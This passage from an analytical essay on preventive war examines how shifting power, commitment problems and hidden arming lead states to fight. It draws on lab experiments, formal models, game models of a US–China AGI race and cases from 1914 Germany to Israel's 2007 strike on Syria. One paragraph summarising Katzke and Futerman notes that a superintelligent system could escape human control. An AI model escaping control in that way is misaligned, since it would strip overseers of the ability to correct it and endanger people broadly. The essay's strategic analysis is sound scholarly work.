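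In one version, B's chance of winning was 80 per cent in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens to B on average (80 per cent of 20, less 5). A could give B only 10 tokens in the first stage and had no reason to give it any in the second, so B should fight at once. In another version, B's chance of winning in the first stage was 70 per cent. Fighting at once was then worth 9 tokens on average, so A could give B enough to avoid a fight.

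B fought in the first stage 56.6 per cent of the time with the larger shift and 41.0 per cent with the smaller one. When A offered all 10 tokens, the rates were 46.8 and 25.1 per cent. B was right to be suspicious, because rising players who reached the second stage offered, on average, less than one token out of ten. B ignored the non-binding plans those players had announced earlier.

Abbink and colleagues also ran the larger shift with binding plans, which let A commit in the first stage to its offer in the second. Early fighting fell to 44.3 per cent. It would probably have fallen further if A had always promised B at least the 11 tokens that B could expect from war, but A promised less in 42.2 per cent of cases. B fought in about 60 per cent of those cases and in 32 per cent of the others. These results are the best experimental evidence that the inability to commit causes some of the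 fighting, though it doesn't cause all of it. Some of the remaining fights may have been about fairness, since B fought about one time in nine even in the second stage, when fighting was worth only one token to B.

Better information may not do much to prevent war when power is shifting. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports much more conflict in laboratory experiments when there was a commitment problem, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. In the Nanjing experiments, preventive wars were less frequent when players could chat beforehand or faced the same partner every time. Raising the cost of a fight from 5 tokens to 9 had a stronger effect, and almost eliminated these wars when A offered everything it could in the first stage.

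## Shifts in power that an actor chooses to bring about

A chosen power shift, unlike the shifts in Powell's model, results from an actor's own decision to invest, for example in a fleet, a nuclear weapon or an AI system. The actor can guess how its rivals will react, so it isn't obvious why it would go ahead with a programme that would provoke one of them into attacking.

### Bargaining over power itself

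Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects to the standard theory with a model in which two states divide both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. The state that would otherwise grow stronger can hand over or destroy some of those resources now, so that it won't be strong enough to gain by breaking its promises later. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would have been.

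In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 70 per cent, and B attacks if it will rise above about 61. A could prevent the attack by scrapping enough of its new weapons to stop at 60. It would give up only a quarter of its expected gain in strength, and peace would be worth about 4.3 years' prizes to it, compared with 2.4 from war.

States do sometimes bargain in this way. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that restraint is more common than the record shows, because a government that expects a programme to cause a war may never start it. This is plausible but hard to test. The 1922 treaty is good evidence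 that states will trade away power, but weaker evidence that doing so prevents wars, because Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without it.

Bargaining over power can fail for several reasons. A state can't hand over experience, morale or knowledge. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided into smaller steps. The rising state, A, can in principle still forgo the weapon, but if its rival, B, is growing too, A becomes the declining side and has the same fear that B had.

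Another difficulty is that the things people want are often also sources of strength. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux shows that war can follow in such cases when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining state does, and so won't make large sacrifices now for later gains.

Concessions to one rival also weaken a state against all the others, and they can endanger the leaders who make them. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi after he signed another naval agreement.

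AI programmes seem to have most of these problems. Governments could divide up chips fairly precisely, but those chips also earn money. Researchers can't unlearn a method, and a country that holds back to reassure one rival may fall behind another. Any such bargain also depends on B being able to tell whether A is keeping it.

### Arming in secret

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined what happens when a state can't tell whether its rival is arming. They argue that if arming is visible and would justify an attack, the threat of attack is enough to deter the rival from arming. Preventive war over a shift in power that the rival chooses to bring about therefore requires some uncertainty about whether the rival is arming.

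Suppose A and B are bargaining over a stake worth 100. A can get 30 without a new weapon and 70 with it, and the weapon costs A 10 to build. B can attack before the weapon is ready. The attack would destroy the programme, and each side would lose 20.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A gets 30, B gets 70 | A gets 10, B gets 50 |
| A arms | A gets 60, B gets 30 | A gets 0, B gets 50 |

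If B can see what A is doing, it will attack when A arms, because attacking gets it 50 rather than 30. Otherwise it will leave A alone. A therefore gets 0 by arming and 30 by not arming, so it doesn't arm and there is no war.

Suppose B sees nothing until the weapon is finished. If B never attacked, A would arm. If A always armed, B would attack, and then A would do better not to arm. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. A arms half the time, which makes attacking and waiting equally good for B. B attacks three-quarters of the time, which makes arming and not arming equally good for A. Half of B's attacks hit a country that wasn't arming. On average A gets 15 and B gets 50, so both do worse than if B could see whether A was arming.

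B can avoid this even with imperfect intelligence. If B would detect a programme more than half the time, A would expect less than 30 from arming, even if B attacked only when it had evidence.

Reducing what B loses by attacking, however, leads to more mistaken attacks. If B lost 10 instead of 20, A would arm only a quarter of the time, but B would attack as often as before, and three-quarters of its attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro likewise find in their model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be launched against a state that isn't arming.

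They use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main illustration. They argue that the Bush administration was willing to attack on ambiguous evidence because it expected fairly small losses from a war and thought an Iraqi nuclear weapon would greatly shift power. Iraq's denials could not reassure it, because a government with a hidden programme would have issued them too. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

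This explains why weak evidence didn't stop the invasion, but it explains the timing less well. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A government worried mainly about uncertainty could have given them a few more months. Supporters of the war replied that Iraq was cooperating only because of the troops near its border, who could not stay indefinitely. That reply has some merit, but the administration probably also had other motives, and it may have misjudged the evidence.

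### Watching a programme make progress

Debs and Monteiro treat arming as a single decision, whereas a nuclear programme takes years and may stall. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that invests in such a programme while a rival observes its progress imperfectly. If the two can't reach a deal, the rival waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. It may wait too long, because the programme has advanced faster than the rival realised, or it may attack a programme that had stalled.

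Bas and Coe also find that delaying a programme, or monitoring it more closely, can encourage a state to pursue one. This is probably because a rival confident of spotting the final stage has less need to attack early, so the early years of a programme are safer. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds sabotage and missile defence to the measures that could backfire, and notes that a policy may discourage one state while encouraging another. In the one-step example above, better detection could only help, because B could not watch and attack later.

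Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a programme is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, even though it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a late offer will refuse an early deal and keep building. If the same is true of AI, governments that plan to negotiate only once a rival is close to superintelligence may be giving that rival a reason to get close.

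Waiting also requires enough time between the warning and the finished weapon. If AI systems speed up AI research, the last stage could be much shorter than it is for a nuclear programme, so B would have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and risking a surprise.

### Game models of the AGI race

Several researchers have modelled the race to AGI as a game between two countries, usually the United States and China. The researchers disagree about cooperation mainly because they make different assumptions about what each country would gain by racing while the other holds back.

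In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building them costs 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each loses 1. If only one builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2, so both countries build.

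Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the AGI race may or may not have this structure. Each country chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and receives W, while the other receives L. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

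(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains, before counting the risk, by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose W is 100, L is 20 and x is 20 per cent. This gain is then 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 26 | −4 |
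| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. When c is 40, it prefers to keep to the baseline pace if its rival does, but to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Restraint is then stable if each country trusts the other enough, which with these numbers means thinking there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back.

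Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. Like those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, they assume that it would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, racing could provoke an attack by a nuclear-armed rival, a system powerful enough to defeat any army could escape control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the right-hand column of the table.

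In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The argument requires this order, although the printed table appears to reverse it.) A state should then hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification, or checking that an agreement is being kept, could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the low threshold comes from the payoffs they chose. A leader who thinks the chance of losing control is small, and that rivals wouldn't dare to attack, may still think the gains from winning justify a race.

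The two governments also need to agree about the danger. If one thinks c is 40 and the other thinks it is 10, the more optimistic government will accelerate, and the other will follow once it realizes this. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* suggests that even a shared belief in the danger may not be enough, because each side fears the other's victory more than an unsafe system. But that fear can cause a race in a trust dilemma as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the countries might still be able to agree if each could check on the other.

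Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which two countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. The incentives get worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

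Root also finds that playing the game repeatedly makes competition worse, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. In their repeated version, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI each round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10 and each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable if it earns at least about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be 14. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems nearer.

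Abraham and colleagues' model does not include an option to attack. If a country expected its rival to respond to unilateral acceleration with sabotage that lowered its payoff by more than 14, it would prefer restraint even when c is 10. Proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, rely on this kind of threat. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat works only if the rival can see that the country is accelerating.

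### How visible an AI programme is

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any state could hide a superintelligence project, because outsiders can monitor its energy use, supply chains, construction sites and researchers. They accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the number of chips needed.

Better algorithms pose a serious problem because B can count A's chips correctly and still misjudge how close A is to a dangerous system. Suppose B believes that training such a system would take 100,000 chips, and knows that A's largest site has 30,000. If A's researchers find a method that needs only 25,000, the site is already big enough.

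B could also see from A's chips and power lines that A has the capacity to build superintelligence without knowing whether A has decided to build it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, since it would need the largest data centres. This seems doubtful, because companies also want enormous data centres for commercial products and can use the same chips to train a more powerful system.

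This is close to the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken attacks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the ambiguity is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because B may attack a project that doesn't exist.

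Better security could make this worse. If A protects its algorithms from spies, B can't copy them, but B also loses some of its best evidence of A's progress. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar dilemma for the United States, whose rivals may keep pace if they can steal its research and may resort to force if they can't.

Visible hardware still gives governments something to bargain over. Chadefaux argues that intangible strengths matter mostly in combination with material ones, so states can offset an advantage in knowledge by adjusting material strengths. If a new algorithm made each chip twice as useful, an agreement could halve the number of chips allowed. But the other parties would first have to learn about the algorithm, and the country that discovered it would have a strong reason not to tell them.

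## Whether rising or declining powers start wars

In most of the examples so far, the declining side has had the reason to attack. The rising side should wait, because it can soon get a better deal, or better odds if it has to fight. But many wars don't seem to fit this pattern. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) quotes the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who thought that the weaker side had started almost all the major wars of the twentieth century. The paper adds that Germany and Japan were both weaker than the United States when they went to war with it in 1941, and that both had been gaining on it.

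### The dissatisfied challenger

Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958. He argued that the strongest state creates an international order that benefits itself and its allies. States that do well under this order support it, but a state that becomes powerful later may want different rules. Organski thought war was most likely when such a state approaches parity with the leader, because it then has a fair chance of winning. Researchers usually define parity as 80 per cent of the leader's power.

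Supporters of power transition theory disagree about when the challenger attacks. Organski first thought that it attacked before overtaking the leader, based on a few cases from the 1930s. He and Jacek Kugler looked at more cases in *The War Ledger* (1980) and concluded that it attacked afterwards. Twenty years later, other supporters of the theory reported that the risk of war rises before the challenger overtakes the leader and falls afterwards. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on the subject, Levy considers the question unresolved.

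Both answers are a problem for the theory. A challenger that attacks before overtaking the leader will probably lose, and Organski himself called such an attack foolish. A challenger that has already overtaken the leader can probably get much of what it wants without fighting. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow argue that if everyone can see a shift coming, the rising state should demand concessions as it grows and the declining state should grant them. Grievances would then never build up enough to cause a major war. In their view, power transitions cause small wars, which become big ones when other powers unexpectedly join in.

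Supporters of power transition theory also have to explain why the dominant state doesn't attack first. One answer is that a preventive war would break the dominant state's own rules and might split its alliance. Levy finds this unpersuasive, since allies who benefit from the existing order would presumably fear being dominated by a new power more than they would mind the broken rules.

Dissatisfaction is hard to measure too. Researchers have tried using the similarity of states' alliances and the cost of borrowing, but neither measure has won general acceptance. The American economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880 without a war, which supporters of the theory attribute to American satisfaction with the British-led order. That is plausible, but without an independent measure of satisfaction, they could too easily say the same of any rising state that stayed at peace.

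### The declining leader

Other scholars expect the leading state to attack. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that preventive war is an attractive response to decline while the leading state still has the military advantage. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy expected the preventive motive to depend on how fast a state is declining, how far behind it will fall, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses.

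The last condition explains why very weak states rarely start preventive wars. Levy also notes that a state with an enormous military advantage has little immediate reason to worry about a growing rival. The motive for preventive war should therefore be strongest in a state that can still win but doesn't expect to stay ahead for long.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland expects that when there are several great powers, a declining state will start a major war only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, but that when there are only two, it might attack even if it is no stronger than its rival. He also argues that a state fears decline most when it leads in military power but lags in the economic resources and population that will support military power later.

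The type of government may also matter. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller 1992) found that declining authoritarian leaders had usually preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy had ever started one. If Betts is right to call the 2003 invasion of Iraq preventive, it is at least a partial exception, although Iraq was never going to overtake the United States.

### A growing state held back by a stronger one

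Monteiro and Debs offer a reason why a weak but growing state might attack. In their theory, the state needs resources or markets that a stronger state controls. The stronger state can use tariffs or sanctions to take part of whatever the weaker one produces, and it can't credibly promise to stop. Like the subjects of North's absolute ruler, the weaker state therefore invests less than it otherwise would, so it loses growth by staying at peace.

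Suppose the weaker state's output is 20 times the square root of its investment. Its surplus would be largest if it invested 100 and produced 200. But the weaker state keeps only what it could secure by force. If it would win a war 30 per cent of the time, it keeps 30 per cent of any extra output, so it invests only 9.

| Weaker state's chance of winning | Investment | Output | Surplus | Surplus lost |
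|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 60 | 51 | 49 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 70% | 49 | 140 | 91 | 9 |
| No stronger state to fear | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a war this year would cost the two sides a total of 20 over this year and next, and they care equally about both years. The winner could invest freely next year and get the full surplus of 100. In Monteiro and Debs's two-year model, no deal can prevent war if peace would waste more than the war would cost. War therefore follows if the weaker state's chance of winning next year will be 30 or 50 per cent, but not if it will be 70 per cent.

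This is true even if the weaker state is rising. If its chance of winning is 20 per cent this year and 30 per cent next year, war still follows this year. If it waited until it was much stronger, it could secure better terms in peace and would not need to fight. So if a rising state ever fights for this reason, it does so while still weak.

However, the model doesn't determine which side attacks. Once no deal is possible, either state might attack, and in this example the stronger state would also gain by taking over the weaker one's economy. Monteiro and Debs therefore show that a rising state can have a reason to fight, but not that it is more likely than its rival to start the war.

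Their main evidence is from the Second World War. Germany's economy grew from 31 per cent of America's in 1929 to 43 per cent in 1938, and Japan's grew from 15 per cent in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940. Both countries depended on American resources, and the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941.

The starting date makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because 1929 was the end of an American boom and the Depression followed. More seriously, Japan was no longer clearly rising once it had lost its oil. Levy suggests that the attack on Pearl Harbor may have been preventive. Monteiro and Debs reply that fear of decline alone doesn't explain why the two countries couldn't agree on something better than war. This is a fair point, but the same war can still count as an attack by a rising power or by a declining one, depending on whether one looks at the previous decade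 or the following year.

### Statistical tests

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expected power instead of observed power. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future strength, and used it to estimate the state's future chance of winning a war against another state. When that chance was expected to rise, the other state was more likely to start a war. This finding directly supports the preventive argument because it concerns who attacks as well as whether there is a war.

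By contrast, Lemke's earlier study, *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), found that the preventive motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. J. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to DiCicco and colleagues' roundtable, cites the study as evidence that leading states are less likely to attack first than challengers are to attack after a transition.

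The two studies' results may differ because they measured the motive differently. Bell and Johnson's approach seems closer to the theory, which is about the future. But their forecasts came from a statistical model, and the leaders may have expected something else. Even if the forecasts were accurate, the effect is an average, so the rising side could still have attacked in many wars.

Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, uses data on wars since 1648 to argue that rising and dominant powers have fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. He finds no support for power transition theory or for rationalist explanations of war. His evidence is a better objection to power transition theory than to the rationalist explanations. Fearon's rationalist argument is about why states fail to reach a deal, and a promise to respect a rival's standing can be just as hard to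 believe as one about territory.

### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The best-known evidence on rising powers comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. He calls the danger of war between a rising power and a ruling one Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

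Allison's 16 cases are too few to establish that the United States and China have a 75 per cent chance of war. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. As Hanania points out in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Allison accepts that the sample is too small for statistical analysis.

The cases aren't a random sample. Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project found that it never formally defined "rising power" or "ruling power", and that it relied on a single reference work, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, when historians disagreed. Without a fixed rule, a rivalry that ended in war may be more likely to be included because the war made it famous. Allison also replaced one peaceful case with another between his 2015 article and his 2017 book, so the number of wars didn't change.

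The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* calls the project a work in progress and says its researchers are looking for more cases and for numerical measures of "rise" and "rule". Those would help, but the project also needs a comparison group, because great powers fought often in some of these centuries and the list does not include the rate of war for pairs in which neither side was overtaking the other.

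Other explanations fit the same cases equally well. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap* counts ten cases that involved alliances, nine of which led to war, and six that didn't, three of which led to war, so alliances "predict" 12 of the 16 outcomes. With so few cases, though, a difference at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

Allison's count also doesn't show who attacked. Whether a state counts as rising or declining depends on which rival it is compared with. Allison presents the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. Levy objects that the Anglo-German naval race was largely over by 1912 and that Germany was more worried about Russia's growth. Germany was rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia.

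### What leaders expected

All these tests depend on what leaders believed about the future, which is difficult to observe. A government can hide a preventive motive by provoking its rival into attacking first, or it may claim to fear a rival's growth when it only wants territory. Levy concludes that behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to examine what the decision-makers wanted. Records of private discussions are better evidence than speeches, but even in private an official may exaggerate a threat to win an argument.

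Both sides may also expect to decline. Levy's possible examples include 1870, when France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. At least one side may have misjudged the trend, or the two may be looking at different things. For example, a global power may fear losing its worldwide position while a regional power fears losing control of its neighbourhood.

### An AI race in which both sides feel behind

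The same thing could happen in a race to build advanced AI. Suppose A has the best AI systems, while B has more factories and is adding power stations faster. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today. A expects B to copy its methods and outbuild it, which would reduce A's chance to 45 per cent. B expects A's systems to speed up A's research, which would raise A's chance to 75 per cent. Each side therefore expects its own chance of winning to fall by 15 percentage points. If the two sides' combined losses from a war would be less than 15 per cent of the value of what is at stake, and both care enough about the future, each could see a reason to attack.

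A's position resembles the one Copeland considers most dangerous, because A leads today but has a weaker basis for keeping its lead. But if A became confident that its lead would grow, it would have little reason to strike, and B would have the preventive motive instead.

A's attempts to stay ahead could also give B the motive that Monteiro and Debs describe. In 2018 they expected economic ties to help keep the United States and China at peace, partly because China's membership in the World Trade Organization made it costly for the United States to restrict Chinese trade. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. A country that can't buy the chips it needs may value peace less, although nuclear weapons still make war between the two countries extremely dangerous.

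Better information could help in the example above, because A's overall chance of winning can't both rise and fall, but each side might prefer to hide how fast its AI systems were improving. A and B might agree to freeze the balance more easily than if both knew who was rising, since each would think it was stopping the other from pulling ahead. But the agreement would have to cover what each side fears, and a limit on AI systems alone would do little to reassure A about B's factories.

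## Preventive strikes in history

Governments can fear a rival's growth for years without attacking. German generals talked about a preventive war with Russia long before 1914, and the United States twice let a hostile state build nuclear weapons after some Americans had proposed using force to stop it. The preventive wars and raids that did happen are therefore a small and unusual sample of the cases in which leaders considered attacking.

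### Germany and Russia in 1914

In the summer of 1914 the Russian parliament approved a plan to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. French loans were also paying for new railways towards the German border. The railways were a particular threat because Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then move its army east, and this relied on Russia mobilising slowly.

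In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Moltke wanted Germany to fight while it could still win. Jagow later recalled that he had refused, partly because he thought Germany's economic position was improving.

Germany had other options. It had enlarged its army in 1913 and could have raised taxes to enlarge it again. It could also have urged restraint on its ally, Austria-Hungary. An arms agreement might once have been possible. At The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a five-year freeze on the size of armies. The German delegate objected that a country's strength also depended on things like railways and fortresses, which the freeze would not cover. By 1914, Germany would have gained a lot from such a freeze.

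After the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne in 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Russia mobilised, and Germany declared war on it on 1 August. The war did stop Russia's rise for a while. Russia collapsed in 1917 and gave up huge territories in the peace of March 1918. But Germany had brought Britain into the war by invading Belgium, and the United States joined later. Eight months after making peace with Russia, Germany lost to a coalition that included both. A model with only two parties leaves out the danger that other states will join the war.

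Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered. As Fearon notes, some cite the First World War as one that nobody wanted, while Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that German leaders did want it. Fischer emphasised Germany's ambition to become a world power, which would make the Russian threat partly an excuse. Others think the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was gambling that Russia would back down. In 1918 Bethmann privately admitted that the war had been preventive in a sense, but by then he had good reason to prefer that explanation.

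Fear of Russia probably made German leaders more willing to take a risk once the assassination had created a crisis, but it can't explain the timing of the war by itself. Moltke had already called for war "the sooner the better" at a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, and no war followed.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders faced a much shorter deadline. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States responded by freezing Japan's assets. The freeze soon stopped oil shipments to Japan, though President Roosevelt may not have meant to cut off all the oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Its navy had enough oil stored for about two years, or less if it had to fight.

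American shipyards were also building a much larger fleet. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944.

Japan's main alternative to war was to make concessions in return for oil. In November it offered to leave southern Indochina, but the United States also wanted it to leave China. Tojo Hideki, who had become prime minister in October, had argued that giving up China would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and then on Korea. The Finns had a similar fear in 1939, although Japan, unlike Finland, was defending its conquests. Japan had little reason to believe that the Americans would demand nothing more, and the Americans had as little reason to believe that Japan would stay out of China once it had rebuilt its oil reserves.

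On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and within months it had captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But it could not reach the American shipyards that were shifting the naval balance. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, was confident only about the first two years or so of the war, and the government hoped that the Americans would then settle. They did not, and Japan surrendered in 1945. This supports Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection that a theory of preventive war must explain how fighting would remove the danger, because Japan's attack solved its oil shortage for a time but could not have stopped American growth.

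The Roosevelt administration intended its sanctions to restrain Japan. By cutting off the oil, it gave Japan a reason to attack within months.

### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually have them too. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some members of the American elite were still calling for preventive strikes in the 1950s. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech.

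In 1948 the United States had an atomic monopoly but only about 50 bombs, and planners doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. A 1950 policy paper for Truman rejected preventive war for these reasons and because many Americans would find it repugnant. President Eisenhower's administration formally rejected it in late 1954, about a year after he had raised the idea in his letter to Dulles. Both presidents relied instead on allies and a larger arsenal, including the hydrogen bomb.

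China was a much weaker target. Fuhrmann reports that President Kennedy seriously considered using force against its nuclear programme, with options including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested in joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. State Department analysts had argued that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power very little and that a raid might miss important sites. China tested its first bomb the following month.

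Eight years later President Nixon visited Beijing, and the two countries became partners against the Soviet Union. This supports Betts's point that many conflicts cool with time. It doesn't prove that waiting was the safer choice, because nobody in 1964 could have predicted Nixon's visit, and the Cuban missile crisis had nearly made restraint towards the Soviet Union look like a terrible mistake. But the feared shifts in power took place in both cases, and neither led to the war that advocates of an early strike had wanted to fight on better terms.

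### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel tried diplomatic pressure and sabotage before it used its air force. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israeli agents damaged two reactor cores at a French factory in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, which had not yet started operating, in a raid that lasted less than two minutes.

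Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced vary widely. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb with so little.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi programme (1979) | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
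| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

These times depend on nobody noticing what Iraq was doing, which Reiter thinks is unrealistic. French technicians worked at the site every day. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have needed extra fuel, which France could have refused to supply.

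After the raid, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while secretly working to enrich uranium.

Tamsett argues that the raid still helped, because enrichment proved very difficult and Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists hadn't yet solved the problems of designing a weapon, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb by then even with the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. A decade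 later, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

The raid may not explain all of this growth. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have wanted a bomb anyway. Reiter reports that as early as December 1979, Saddam had ordered his scientists to build one. This conflicts with Braut-Hegghammer's account, but Reiter's source is a defector whose honesty others have questioned.

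There is better evidence that the raid led Iraq to continue the work in secret. Foreigners could no longer observe the programme, which in Debs and Monteiro's model makes mistaken attacks like the 2003 invasion more likely.

### Syria, 2007

Israel's raid on Syria in September 2007 is probably the best example of a preventive strike that worked. Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and Israel first asked the United States to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, President George W. Bush thought that the raid would be easy but feared the reaction to attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel then bombed the reactor on its own and destroyed it before it was operating. Syria didn't retaliate, and few foreign leaders criticised the raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence from inspectors, and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

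Syria's nuclear programme depended on foreign help and had only one important site. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that a country with a small programme may find rebuilding too expensive. A country that can already produce its own nuclear fuel can recover faster, and an attack gives it a stronger reason to want a weapon. The argument seems plausible, but Syria is almost the only clear example of a small programme that ended after a strike, and its civil war, which began less than four years later, may also explain why it did not rebuild.

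Both Israeli raids took place well before either target was close to having a weapon. The early timing made them easier to carry out but harder to justify under Webster's test of imminence.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

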